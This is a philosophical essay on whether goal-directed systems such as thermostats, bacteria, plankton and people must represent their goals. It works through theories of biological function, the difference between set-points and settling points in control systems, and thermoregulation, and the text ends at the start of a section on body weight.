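# Set-points, trying and goals: does having a goal require representing it?

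## What is the difference between functioning well, having a set-point, trying and representing a goal?

A goal is the outcome at which a system's behaviour aims, whether or not the system achieves it. Biologists, engineers and philosophers call such behaviour goal-directed, and they apply the term widely. A thermostat holds a room near 20 °C, a bacterium swims towards food, and a person looks for lost keys. We can naturally describe all three by their goals, but it is much less clear whether the description means the same thing each time. The person has in mind something she wants to bring about. Hardly anyone thinks the thermostat does, and people disagree about the bacterium. The philosophical question is whether a system must contain something that stands for a goal in order to have that goal, or whether it is enough that the system behaves in the right way and is organised to do so.

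### Three cases

The thermostat is the simplest case, and most of the vocabulary comes from it. A sensor measures the air temperature, which is the controlled variable, the quantity that the system keeps near some value. That value is the set-point, and the position of the dial fixes it. Engineers call a physical state that fixes the set-point inside a controller a reference signal. The thermostat compares the sensor's reading with the reference signal, then turns the heating on if the room is too cold and off if it is too warm. The heating is the output, and because it changes the temperature that the sensor measures, the causes form a loop. The feedback is negative, which means that a deviation causes a change that reduces the deviation. Draughts, an open window or a frost outside are disturbances, which would change the temperature if the heating did not compensate. Principia Cybernetica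 Web's *Goal-directedness*, an encyclopaedia entry on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), equates the thermostat's setting with its goal.

*Escherichia coli*, the bacterium whose swimming biologists know best, has no dial and only two ways of moving. When its flagella, the filaments that drive it, turn counter-clockwise, it runs more or less straight. When they briefly turn the other way, it tumbles and ends up pointing in a nearly random direction. *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains that the cell is too small to sense a difference in concentration across its own body at swimming speed, so it makes comparisons over time. According to Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, the cell compares present with past concentrations of an attractant, runs if the concentration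 is rising, and otherwise tumbles. A bacterium that follows this rule never steers, but it drifts towards the source because it spends longer going up the gradient than down it.

The set-point here is not obvious. The cell keeps the activity of its own sensor steady, rather than a particular concentration of food. Feedback on the sensor returns that activity to its resting state whenever the input stays constant, as Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) describe in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*. When the food concentration levels off, high or low, the rate of tumbling also returns to its basal value, and *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* concludes that the response depends only on differences in concentration. So the bacterium contains a control loop, but an observer asked what the bacterium was after would not name the quantity that the loop controls.

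It is also uncertain whether "food" is the right answer to that question. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot metabolise and ignores others that it metabolises extensively. He concluded that the cell responds to a chemical's effect on its receptors, regardless of whether the chemical then benefits the cell. Egbert and colleagues collect later evidence that the response is not so separate from metabolism. Other researchers saw *E. coli* swim towards glycerol, which Adler had given as an example of a food that does not attract it, and its movement towards oxygen depends on its metabolism. The glycerol result does not contradict Adler's other finding, that the bacterium swims towards some chemicals it cannot metabolise.

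The person looking for her keys at home may have lost them on the bus. Nothing from the keys then reaches her senses, so she has no gradient to follow and no reading to compare with a set-point. She looks on the hall table, then in yesterday's coat, then in the fridge, and these are all parts of one search because she does each of them for the sake of having the keys.

### Four claims

One can claim that any such system functions well, that it has a set-point, that it is trying, or that it represents what it is trying to achieve. Each claim is stronger than the one before it, at least as people ordinarily use the words. It is easy to slide from one claim to the next, even though none follows automatically from the one before.

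Something functions well if it does what it is for, whether that standard comes from natural selection, design or its contribution to a larger whole. A stag's antlers can function well in this sense. Yet the philosopher of biology Okasha (2022) remarks in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that we can sensibly ask what antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Antlers have no set-point, because they don't correct deviations from any value.

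Having a set-point doesn't seem to be enough for trying. The human body keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent, an example Okasha takes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, through internal adjustments that offset disturbances. This happens even when someone is fast asleep, and it would be odd to say that she is then trying to keep her blood at 90 per cent water. One could reply that her kidneys are trying, but the word seems to add nothing to the description of the loop. Trying means acting to bring something about, with the possibility of failing, and the failure ought to be the agent's. On Hurley's account in *Making Sense of Animals*, an intentional agent does more than correct deviations. It "can try, err, and try again", and can use various means to the same end. A thermostat in a room with the window open in January also falls short of its set-point, but it has only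 one means and keeps using it. Principia Cybernetica Web characterises control systems by the states that they "try to achieve and maintain", but this makes trying part of the definition, when the claim that such systems try needs an argument.

Trying does not obviously require representing what one is trying to achieve. *Portia* spiders make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, and lose sight of it on the way. According to experiments that Okasha reports, the spider follows a rule of thumb, even though it seems to scan the ground before setting off and its route looks planned. The presence or absence of horizontal lines in its field of view determines which way it moves at each moment. If a spider can try to get anywhere, this one is trying to get to its prey, yet the prey is not part of the rule. The case is not conclusive, because the experiments are evidence against a planned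 route, but some other state of the spider, perhaps the one that set it hunting, may still represent the prey.

Writers on artificial agents make the same distinction. An entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, describes agents that represent a desired end state, compare it with their representation of the current state, and plan how to get from the current state to the desired one. It contrasts them with simple reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn from reward, which may learn a rule that maps each state directly to an action. Such a program can repeatedly bring its environment to the same final state without explicitly representing that state.

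### What a system might represent

A representation, in the minimal sense needed here, is an internal state that stands for something, can be present when that thing is absent, and can be wrong or unfulfilled. The thought of the keys meets all these conditions. A representation need not be conscious. Okasha points out that cognitive scientists routinely posit representations in subsystems of which the organism is unaware. Some philosophers require more than this minimum. Tyler Burge, to judge by the review of his *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, distinguishes perception, which represents, from the mere sensory registration of information, and holds that this difference exists in nature.

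It is hard to say whether a thermostat's dial represents a goal. The dial stays at 20 °C when the room is at 16 °C, so the setting is present even when the outcome is not, and in a sense it is then unfulfilled. The dial might *stand for* a temperature of 20 °C, or it might just be a part whose position affects when the heating comes on. Which is right depends on what gives an internal state its content, and there are several competing theories about that.

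A system might also represent different kinds of things. Someone looking for her keys might represent how matters stand now (the hall table is bare), how the world works (keys slip down between sofa cushions), or the outcome to be reached (the keys in her hand). A representation of how the world works is a world model, and it can vary independently of the goal. A burglar and a locksmith may know the same lock equally well but have different aims, and somebody can badly want her keys back with no idea where keys tend to go. Even *E. coli* has a possible representation of how matters stand now. Chemical changes to its receptors reduce their sensitivity while an attractant persists, and so carry a trace of the recent past that the cell can compare with the present. Whether that trace represents anything or merely registers it, it concerns where the bacterium has been. A further argument would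 be needed to show that some state of the cell represents where it is to end up.

The distinction affects what counts as evidence that an animal represents a goal. Finding a map of a maze in a rat's brain would show that the rat has something it can use to get around, but not whether anything in the rat represents the place it is going.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe the role that a representation of the third kind would play. They distinguish goals from reflexes, habits and knowledge about the world, and stress that goals combine with knowledge to guide behaviour. A runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that regular stretching helps will start to stretch, though her goal hasn't changed. Goals also differ from idle desires in that they control what the agent does. A goal representation, then, represents an outcome to be brought about and helps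 to cause the behaviour directed at it. But Abel and Ho treat goals as representations from the start, so their account is of little help in deciding whether something can have a goal without representing it.

### The proposal of 1943

One reason scientists distrusted goals is that they seem to involve backward causation. If the bacterium swims *in order to* reach food, a later event appears to explain what it is doing now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr listed four reasons why teleological notions (notions of purpose, or of what things are for) remain controversial in biology, including backward causation and the suspicion that they bring in a special life force. The problem is worse when the goal is never reached, because an event that never happens cannot cause anything. A salmon, for example,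 may head for its natal stream when the stream has dried up.

The modern discussion owes much to weapons research. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device was not a success, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as the reduction of a gap between a present state and an intended one. He and Bigelow developed the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which counts behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal here is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. They admit that this is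 vague and use examples to clarify it. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its movement does not tend towards a final condition. A gun may serve a purpose, but it can equally well be fired at random. By contrast, they call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful. They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, that is, by the difference at each moment between where the object is and the final state.

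On this account, goal-directed behavior doesn't require a cause in the future. The torpedo turns in response to a signal that has already left the target, and the eventual hit plays no part in causing the turn. Later writers have seen this as the proposal's great merit, and Principia Cybernetica Web calls the explanation of goal-directedness probably the most important innovation of cybernetics. Rosenblueth and colleagues are more reserved. They blame teleology's bad name on the idea of a cause that comes after its effect, but they respond by declaring purposefulness independent of causality and studying it without raising causal questions.

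The proposal fits the torpedo better than it fits the lost keys. Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that attaining a goal requires signals from the goal at some time to direct the behaviour, and keys on a bus send none. Recent definitions that measure goal-directedness by how well the pursuit of a goal predicts behaviour have a related problem. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Since no route is better than any other, a mouse searching for cheese is indistinguishable from one that is wandering.

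Another way to keep the future from acting on the present is to say that the person's intention to find her keys causes the search, since she has the intention now, wherever the keys may be. The 1943 paper comes close to this view when it discusses voluntary action. It says that someone who lifts a glass of water to her mouth selects a purpose, not a series of muscular contractions, and that the purpose of such an act is "a physiological fact". This is surprising, because the paper's declared method is to leave the inside of the object out of account. Okasha reports that Nagel also saw the appeal of explaining goals by intentions, but rejected it as a general account because it makes no sense of goals in organisms that can't have intentions.

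These two ways of avoiding backward causation lead to opposite answers about whether a goal must be represented. On one view, a system has a goal if its organisation keeps bringing it to the same outcome by different routes and despite disturbances, so it doesn't need to represent that outcome. On the other, a system with nothing inside it that stands for the outcome has only a tendency, and we can call that a goal only figuratively.

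Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, leans towards the first answer, arguing that bacteria are adaptive agents, more than automata but not cognitive agents. Okasha leans tentatively towards the second, suggesting that if goal-directed processes have anything objective in common, the most promising candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the process. One way this could work, he says, is that the system compares that inner state with its actual state and then changes its actual state. But a thermostat does very nearly that with its dial. Unless representing a goal takes more than a dial can do, both sides could accept that the thermostat has a goal. They would disagree instead about the bacterium, which has no known part that sets a target for food in the way the dial sets one for temperature.

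## Does functioning well amount to having a goal?

If functioning well were enough for having a goal, we could find out the bacterium's goal by finding out what its swimming is for, which biologists know how to study. Antlers are an obvious problem for this view, because they have a function but no goal. One might reply that antlers are the wrong sort of thing to have a goal, since they don't do anything themselves but are used by the stag. Okasha reports that Mayr made a similar point about organs, holding that the circulation of the blood has a goal and the heart carries it out.

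Behaviour is a fairer test, because it can have both a function and a goal. Often the two seem to be the same. As Okasha says, it makes practically no difference whether we call attracting mates the function or the goal of a bird's dance. If this were true of all behaviour, we could safely infer an animal's goal from the function of what it was doing.

### Wright's plankton

The philosopher Larry Wright gave a counterexample in 1973. Freshwater plankton move up and down over the course of the day. Wright held that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can establish with artificial lights. He thought its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha corrects the biology. Light is the main cue the plankton respond to, but oxygen is unlikely to be why the behaviour is advantageous.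 The leading hypothesis is that it helps them avoid predators.

Wright's argument doesn't depend on the oxygen. In a tank with a lamp and no predators, light no longer indicates danger, but the plankton's movements still depend on the light. *E. coli* likewise swims towards some chemicals that it cannot metabolise.

Wright also thought that a behaviour's function could be a consequence of its goal, but Okasha disagrees. Suppose that a behaviour brings about the goal, which brings about some benefit. If the benefit helps the animal to survive, so does reaching the goal, and which of the two effects we call the function is partly a matter of convention. This argument is also a problem for the corrected example. If the predators hunt by sight, the plankton escape because they stay in dim water, so escaping is a consequence of the goal and doesn't merely accompany it. We could therefore say that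 constant light is both the goal and a function of the behaviour. The example may show less than Wright wanted, but it still shows that we need different evidence for claims about the goal and claims about the function, because the lamp reveals what the plankton adjust to but not why selection favoured that adjustment.

One could also object that light is only a cue and the goal is safety. A driver who follows signs to the airport adjusts her route to the signs, but her goal is the airport, and she will stop trusting the signs if they lead her into a field. Nothing in Wright's example suggests that plankton under a lamp do anything comparable. Either their goal is a certain level of light, or it is safety and they can't notice when they have missed it. Adding safety as a goal makes no difference to how the plankton move, and the only reason to add it is that we already know the function.

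### What "well" means

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The philosopher Carl Hempel tried to explain the difference by saying that pumping, unlike the noise, is needed for the "proper working" of the organism. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, objects that an organism's working properly just is its performing its functions properly, so the function of the part depends on a function of the whole. For example, a freshwater protozoan has a vacuole that expels excess water. To explain the vacuole's function this way, we have to say what the protozoan's function is. Either we name one and have to explain that in turn, or we have no answer. The main accounts of function stop this regress in different places, and where they stop it determines whether having a function brings a goal with it.

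One account of function appeals to history. Wright's article proposed that a heart is there because it pumps blood, not because it makes a noise. According to Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, much of the later work in effect refined that idea. The resulting theory of selected effects, which Barandiaran and Rama associate with the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, among others, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, says that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. A heart functions well if it does what led selection to favour earlier hearts. A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on why selection favoured those earlier hearts. Allowing for malfunction in this way is an advantage, because knowing which part is malfunctioning guides medical research and treatment, as Garson observes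 in *Function and Teleology*, giving the example of the myelin around nerve fibres in multiple sclerosis.

Cummins denies that selection can explain why an animal has a heart. On his view, the animal has one because of the genetic plan it inherited. Mutation produces new plans regardless of what the resulting organs do, and selection only weeds out the bad ones. He concedes that selection can explain why animals of that sort exist at all, and a defender of selected effects can reply that the theory needs no more than this. But even if the defender is right, having a selected effect doesn't amount to having a goal, because antlers have selected effects without having goals. Some philosophers nevertheless ground goals directly in selection. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) gives the example of a heart, whose goal is to beat because selection favoured hearts for beating.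 If we use "goal" this way, antlers have goals too, and we need another word for what the lamp experiment reveals about the plankton.

Cummins's own proposal ends the regress at whatever capacity we want to explain. On his account, a part's function is what it contributes to a capacity of the larger system, according to a correct analysis of how the system has that capacity. An assembly line can make its product because each worker can do a particular job, and a worker's function is the job that helps explain how the line makes the product. Similarly, the heart functions as a pump relative to an explanation of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and waste.

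One could also explain how the circulatory system makes its throbbing sound by saying that the heart sets the tempo. Cummins thinks that talk of functions has little point here, because the parts' capacities are hardly simpler than the capacity they explain, or different from it in kind, and the parts' organisation explains very little. He accepts that this makes it a matter of degree how appropriate such talk is.

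On this account "well" means only that the part does what the analysis describes. Cummins even requires that a part be capable of performing its function, which makes it hard to say that a badly damaged heart is failing to perform its function. Having a function also doesn't imply having a goal. Cummins imagines a ruin in which a large stone has fallen onto a mosaic and happens to cast a shadow that shows the time of day. Local people have told the time by it for centuries, and he allows that this is now its function, although nobody put it there for that purpose. The stone has this function without having a goal. An organism can also have a goal without a function, because on this account it has a function only as part of something larger, as a bee does in a hive. The woman looking for her keys has a goal whether or not she has a function in anything larger.

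### Self-maintenance

Barandiaran and Rama stop the regress at the organism as it is now. A living thing uses energy to produce the parts that keep it going. The liver, lungs and veins depend on the heart's pumping for their upkeep, and the heart depends on them, so a heart that fails is soon damaged by its own failure. The heart's function is therefore to pump at the rate the rest of the body needs. More generally, a part functions well if it does what the rest of the organisation relies on it to do. This view is attractive because the standard comes from the system itself, not from its ancestors or from what an investigator wants to explain.

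This may not be enough to produce a standard. An animal needs its heart to stay alive, but a vortex also needs a supply of energy to keep going, and no one thinks a vortex has failed at something when it dies down. Barandiaran and Rama reply in effect that living things produce their own components and actively mark themselves off from their surroundings, for instance with a membrane. This is a real difference in how things persist, but Barandiaran and Rama would need a further argument to show that persisting is something a thing can do well or badly.

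Two examples that Cummins used against older theories are also awkward for this one. In some species of salmon, the working of the sex organs kills the fish. One could say that these organs maintain the lineage, but then the thing maintained is no longer the individual fish. In the other example, pigeons have plenty of food and no serious predators. Flying might then only waste their energy, yet we would still say their wings are for flying.

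Still, of the accounts that don't assume goals from the start, this one comes closest to supplying them. Barandiaran and Rama call self-maintenance the system's ultimate goal, and they extend the idea from bodies to behaviour. In their view, a habit strengthens whatever supports it. A network of interdependent habits makes up an agent with an identity to maintain.

But they don't infer particular goals from this alone. They warn against treating a goal as the state in which a system ends up, since the system could then never fail and the primary goal of every living thing would be to die. They count behaviour as goal-directed only if the goal shapes how the behaviour begins, how it adjusts to obstacles, and what the agent does after success or failure. Their example is someone at a party who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass and tries the fridge, the pantry, a shop and finally a café.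 On their view, ginger ale contributes to self-maintenance partly because the drink expresses the person's identity, which seems a rather stretched sense of self-maintenance. A heart can pump well without doing anything of this kind.

### Functions that depend on goals

Another way to stop the regress is to say that the system has a goal. On this view, which Tugby, in *Teleology*, attributes to Nagel and the philosopher Christopher Boorse, something has a function because it contributes to a goal of the system it belongs to. Shivering, for instance, contributes to the goal of keeping the body at 37 °C. Bigelow and Pargetter, in *Functions*, also count William Wimsatt among the advocates of these "goal theories" and describe their own theory as related. Tugby applies the idea to a thermostat. If the whole device is goal-directed, we can say that the function of its bimetallic strip is to gauge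 temperature. A part functions well if it helps the system reach its goal.

This explains why antlers have a function but no goal, because the goals they contribute to are the stag's. It also fits Okasha's observation that we can restate the goal of a behaviour as a goal of the whole organism. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer climate, then that is the swallow's goal in flying south. We can't always restate functions this way.

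If shivering has a function on this account, it follows trivially that some system has a goal. But we can't use this inference to discover goals, because we have to know that the body has the goal of staying at 37 °C before we can say that shivering has the function of contributing to it. Similarly, if someone is a widow, she was once married, but we have to know about the marriage before we can call her a widow. Boorse and Nagel explain functions in terms of goals, so they need an account of goals that doesn't mention functions. Nagel's account, known as the system-property view, appeals to how the system is organised to keep reaching the same outcome.

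The plankton also raise a difficulty for this account. If their only goal is a constant level of light, then avoiding predators is not a function of their movements, even if selection favoured the movements for that reason. We could add survival to their goals, as biologists do when they write as if organisms were trying to maximise their fitness. But unless something about the plankton's organisation shows that they pursue survival as well as constant light, we would be adding the goal only to get the right function.

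### A heart, an accident and a misdirected weapon

On all four accounts, an ordinary heart has the function of pumping blood, and none of them requires the heart to have a goal of its own. Natural selection favoured hearts for pumping, and pumping explains circulation, sustains the other organs and contributes to the body's goals. Because these facts normally occur together, the heart is a poor example for deciding between the accounts.

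Suppose a heap of molecules accidentally forms an exact duplicate of a woman looking for her keys. The duplicate has no ancestors, so on the theory of selected effects her heart has no function, although it pumps as well as the original. The heart does have a function on the other accounts, on which function depends only on what it does now. The duplicate also looks on the hall table and in the coat, and it is hard to deny that she is looking for keys, even though she has never owned any. Tugby says that a goal-directed machine could arguably come about by accident, as long as it had the right organisation. If the same is true of the duplicate, she has a goal although none of her organs has a selected function. A defender of selected effects could accept this and say that goals have a different basis from functions. Someone who also explains the content of thoughts by selected functions would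 find this harder to accept, because on that view the duplicate has no thought of the keys either.

The weapon is the opposite case, a good pursuer that does the wrong thing. Tugby reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that a weapon might be organised so that it kills innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions. Suppose an engineer wants a missile to destroy tanks and builds it to steer towards the strongest source of heat. It turns towards a bus and follows when the bus swerves. The missile is functioning badly by the standard of what the engineer designed it for. Yet it is homing on the bus as accurately as it would on any tank, and it has no mechanism that would turn it away from a target that isn't a tank.

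The engineer's intentions don't help us predict where the missile will go next. Tugby gives a further reason for leaving them out, which is that explaining a machine's goal by its designer's intention only explains one notion of purpose by another. This should persuade someone who hopes to reduce purposes to mechanisms, as the defenders of the system-property view do, but not someone who thinks that all goals ultimately come from minds. That person can say that the missile has no goal and that the engineer merely failed to achieve hers. The same 1950 paper contains a challenge to this reply, quoted at the opening of *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices. A car is following a man along a road in order to run him down. What important difference does it make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or a mechanism is driving it? It may make no difference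 to predicting the car's path, but it does affect whether anyone wants the man dead.

The accounts of function also disagree about the missile. The selected-effects account doesn't apply directly, because nothing selected the missile, but if we substitute design for selection, its function is to destroy tanks. Cummins sets designers' intentions aside, so for him the heat sensor has a function relative to the missile's capacity to track hot objects, including buses. The goal-contribution account implies that the sensor is functioning *well*, since it helps the missile reach the bus. An engineer would find it strange to say this about a fault, and we can avoid saying it only by judging the sensor against the army's goals instead of the missile's.

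On a self-maintenance view, by contrast, the missile is not aiming at anything, neither the tank nor the bus, because it does nothing to keep itself in existence and destroys itself if it succeeds. Barandiaran and Rama argue that the normative side of goal-directedness is missing in machines, because a machine typically faces no consequences when it fails to meet the goals its designers gave it. But then a thermostat has no goal either, since the people in the room, not the thermostat, suffer when the heating fails.

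## When does a regulated system have a set-point?

A thermostat can have a set-point whether or not anything matters to it, so we can ask when a system has a set-point before deciding which systems have goals. The thermostat seems to have one because its dial is set to 20 °C. A room without a dial can hold its temperature just as steadily, though, and physiologists have argued for decades about whether anything in the body works like a dial.

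### A thermostat that never reaches its setting

Take a room that loses heat in proportion to the difference between its own temperature, T, and the temperature outside, T_out. If we measure time in hours and choose the insulation conveniently,

dT/dt = −(T − T_out) + u,

where u is the heating in degrees per hour. Suppose the thermostat sets the heating in proportion to how far the room is below 20 °C, which engineers call proportional control:

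u = 9(20 − T) while T is below 20, and u = 0 otherwise.

When it is 0 °C outside, the room's temperature T stops changing when T = 9(20 − T), which happens at 18 °C. When it is 10 °C outside, the room settles at 19 °C. The room warms by only one degree, whereas an unheated room would warm by ten, so the thermostat removes nine tenths of the effect of the weather. But the room can't settle at 20 °C while it is colder than that outside, because at 20 °C the heater would be off and the room would cool. A more sensitive thermostat leaves a smaller gap, only 0.2 degrees when it is 0 °C outside if we replace the 9 with 99. It can't close the gap, because the heater runs only when the room is below 20 °C.

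Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology*, define a set-point as the value of the input at which the output just rises above its resting level, and an operating point as the value at which the system settles. On these definitions the room's set-point is 20 °C, while 18 °C is its operating point, which changes with the weather. They argue that mammals and birds regulate their temperature in this way. An animal has to become warmer before it pants, and has to stay warmer to go on panting. Because these animals constantly produce heat that they must lose, at least one of their cooling mechanisms is always active, so the body is never at that mechanism's set-point.

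### The same equation without a dial

If we multiply out 9(20 − T) we get 180 − 9T, and the room's equation becomes

dT/dt = −(T − T_out) + 180 − 9T.

This also describes a room with no thermostat. The 180 could be a heater that always runs at the same power, and the −9T could be heat leaking into pipes of iced water at 0 °C, nine times as readily as it leaks outdoors. Below 20 °C, the room's temperature would follow the same course as it would with a thermostat, but nothing in the room measures the temperature or compares it with anything. The room has a settling point, a value at which opposing processes balance without a reference signal. We can calculate that the heater and the pipes would cancel out at 20 °C, but no part of the room corresponds to that number.

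We therefore can't use a record of the room's temperature on cold days to work out which room we are in. We have to look at the heater or interfere with something.

| | Thermostat | Constant heater and iced pipes |
|---|---|---|
| Room temperature, 0 °C outside | 18 °C | 18 °C |
| Room temperature, 10 °C outside | 19 °C | 19 °C |
| Heater's output, 0 °C outside | 18 degrees per hour | 180 degrees per hour |
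| Heater's output, 10 °C outside | 9 degrees per hour | 180 degrees per hour |
| Room temperature, 30 °C outside | 30 °C | 21 °C |

The last row differs because the thermostat cannot cool its room. On a hot day, the room without a thermostat is better regulated. This difference comes only from the equipment, and the two rooms would match again if the thermostat could run a cooler by the same rule.

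Finding an adjustment that changes where a system comes to rest isn't enough to show that it has a reference signal, because systems with only a settling point can be adjusted too. If we turn the dial from 20 to 22 on a freezing day, the room warms from 18 °C to 19.8 °C. The other room has no dial, but turning its heater up from 180 to 198 gives the same result.

Disabling the sensor is more informative. Suppose we jam the thermostat's reading at 18 °C on the freezing day. The heater then keeps supplying 18 degrees per hour whatever the room's temperature, and when the weather warms to 10 °C the room rises to 28 °C instead of 19 °C. The heater and the walls still work, but nothing corrects the temperature any more. The other room has no reading to jam. Insulating its iced pipes would also end the regulation, but only by stopping the flow of heat that was cooling the room.

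Physiologists do a version of this experiment. As Mitchell and colleagues explain, we can't properly measure how panting depends on temperature while panting is changing the temperature, and we can't break that feedback loop in an intact animal. Experimenters therefore hold some temperatures fixed and vary others. Claus Jessen kept the skin temperature of goats constant with a water spray and bath, and used heat exchangers in their blood vessels to warm or cool the trunk and the brain separately. Experiments like this can locate the temperature at which a response begins and measure how steeply it increases. They don't by themselves show whether the animal compares its temperature with a stored value.

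### A set-point made of reaction rates

A thermostat can reach 20 °C if the error controls how fast the heating changes, instead of controlling the heating directly:

du/dt = k(20 − T), with k greater than zero.

The heating now keeps increasing while the room is too cold and decreasing while it is too warm, so the system can settle only at 20 °C. On the freezing day the heater ends up supplying 20 degrees per hour, and on the milder day 10. This is called integral control because the output depends on the integral, or accumulated sum, of past errors. The heater can stay on when the current error is zero because past errors have already raised its output.

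Integral control removes the error only if the loop is stable, the heater is powerful enough and the disturbance is constant. If the outside temperature falls steadily by c degrees per hour, the heating has to keep increasing to match, and the room stays c/k degrees below 20. Removing that error requires a controller matched to steadily changing disturbances. The internal model principle is the general form of this requirement.

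Integral control doesn't need a dial or a stored number either. *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks* (Briat, Gupta and Khammash, 2014) proposes a controller for living cells that consists of four chemical reactions. It regulates a molecule X using two controller molecules, Z₁ and Z₂. The cell makes Z₁ at a constant rate μ, and makes Z₂ at a rate θX, proportional to the amount of X. When a Z₁ meets a Z₂, the two destroy each other. Z₁ also promotes the production of X, either directly or through other reactions.

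Each encounter removes one molecule of each kind, so encounters don't affect the difference between their numbers. The average difference changes only through production:

d(Z₁ − Z₂)/dt = μ − θX.

This can be zero only when X = μ/θ. If μ is 10 molecules per minute and θ is 0.5 per minute, the cell settles at an average of 20 molecules of X. If X then starts to break down twice as fast, the amount of X falls, the cell makes less Z₂, more Z₁ survives, and production of X rises until the average is 20 again. Briat and colleagues prove that this works for a large class of reaction networks, even when the molecules are so few that chance has a large effect on their numbers. In some cases the randomness stabilises a loop that would be unstable without it.

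This controller clearly has a set-point, but it is hard to say where it is. The quantity of Z₁ can't be the reference, because it rises when the cell has to do more to maintain X. Briat and colleagues call the production of Z₁ the reference reaction, but they add that it only partly fixes the value, since θ matters too. An ordinary thermostat is similar. If its sensor reads two degrees too high, integral control will hold the room at 18 °C with the dial at 20. Still, the dial is a separate part. In the words of Oxford University Press's textbook supplement *Box Extension 10.3*, it is something "that is not a temperature, but corresponds to a temperature", whether or not we say that it represents one. The nearest equivalent in the cell is the production of Z₁, which runs at a constant rate. It could be called a reference signal, because the reactions in effect compare it with a measurement,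 but it corresponds to 20 molecules of X only in combination with θ.

*E. coli* appears to have a set-point of this sort. According to Briat and colleagues, Yi and colleagues showed in 2000 that integral feedback explains how the activity of the bacterium's receptors returns so exactly to its resting level in the prevalent model of chemotaxis. In that model, one enzyme adds methyl groups to the receptors at a steady rate, and another removes them faster when the receptors are more active. The two rates match at only one level of activity, whatever the concentration of attractant outside, so they fix the bacterium's set-point for receptor activity.

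### Fever and the body's thermostat

Someone with a fever may shiver and pull up the blankets even though she is already warmer than usual. If she had reached the same temperature by running on a hot day, she would sweat and look for shade. Her temperature alone can't explain the difference. The traditional explanation is that fever, unlike exertion, raises the set-point.

The thermostat works the same way. If we turn up the dial on a freezing day until the room settles at 19 °C, the heater's output rises from 18 to 19 degrees per hour. If milder weather brings the room to 19 °C, the output falls to 9. But this reasoning doesn't establish that the body has a reference signal. The same rise occurs in the room with the iced pipes if we turn up its constant heater until the room reaches 19 °C, because the net heating from the heater and pipes together also goes from 18 to 19. Fever is good evidence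 that the control system has changed, rather than the load on it. The change might be in a reference signal or in any other property that affects where the system settles.

In the 1960s physiologists thought they might have found the source of the body's temperature set-point. Some neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, change their firing rate when the temperature of the hypothalamus changes, while others fire steadily. The steady neurons seemed able to provide a reference signal for a "master controller", which would compare the two signals and direct shivering, sweating and all the other responses. According to Mitchell and colleagues, most specialists have since abandoned the idea of a master controller and no longer think a reference signal is needed.

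They illustrate the alternative with a tank of water that has two floats, one attached by a lever to an inlet valve and the other to an outlet valve. If extra water raises the level, one float opens the outlet until as much flows out as in. If the tank leaks, the other float opens the inlet. The level stays within narrow bounds although nothing in the tank sets a target for it. The lengths of the levers fix the level, but they are not a target, because nothing compares them with the height of the water. Unlike the room with iced pipes, the tank has parts that respond to the level by opening valves. It therefore has thresholds, the levels at which the valves begin to open, and these are set-points in the sense that Mitchell and colleagues prefer.

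Romanovsky (2007), in *Thermoregulation*, argues that the body has many such thresholds and no single set-point. On his view, shivering, sweating and the widening of blood vessels in the skin each have their own loop, with its own nerve pathways and mixture of signals from the skin and the core. They appear coordinated, without needing a coordinator, because they all affect the same body. When one response cools the body, the temperature drops below the threshold for another, which then stops or never starts.

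Romanovsky's best evidence is that the thresholds can move separately. In shock caused by endotoxin, a bacterial poison, the hypothalamic temperature at which animals begin to generate extra heat falls by about 2 °C, while the temperature at which they begin to release heat through the skin of the tail falls by a few tenths of a degree at most. Changing a single set-point would move both thresholds together. Critics reply that an animal in shock has to keep its blood vessels narrow to maintain its blood pressure, so it can't use them to control temperature. Romanovsky answers that why the thresholds separate doesn't matter, as long as they can. This seems a sound objection to a single controller with fixed connections to every response. A defender could still say that a central controller exists and that other systems sometimes override it.

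*The thermoregulation system and how it works* (2018) presents a "dynamic federation of independent thermoeffector loops" as the consensus, but *Temperature modulates PVN pre-sympathetic neurones via transient receptor potential ion channels* still describes the brain's coordination of thermoeffector responses as unresolved. Romanovsky and Mitchell's group largely agree about the mechanism but disagree about the vocabulary. Romanovsky would drop the term "set point", because people associate it with a reference signal that doesn't exist, and would call the regulated temperature a balance point. Mitchell and colleagues would keep "set-point" for the threshold of each response. In *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, each response has a set-point, and the body as a whole has a balance point that emerges from them.

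If this account of the mechanism is right, "the set-point" of body temperature is shorthand for thresholds that usually move together. The shorthand is useful for describing fever but fails in endotoxin shock.

### Body weight

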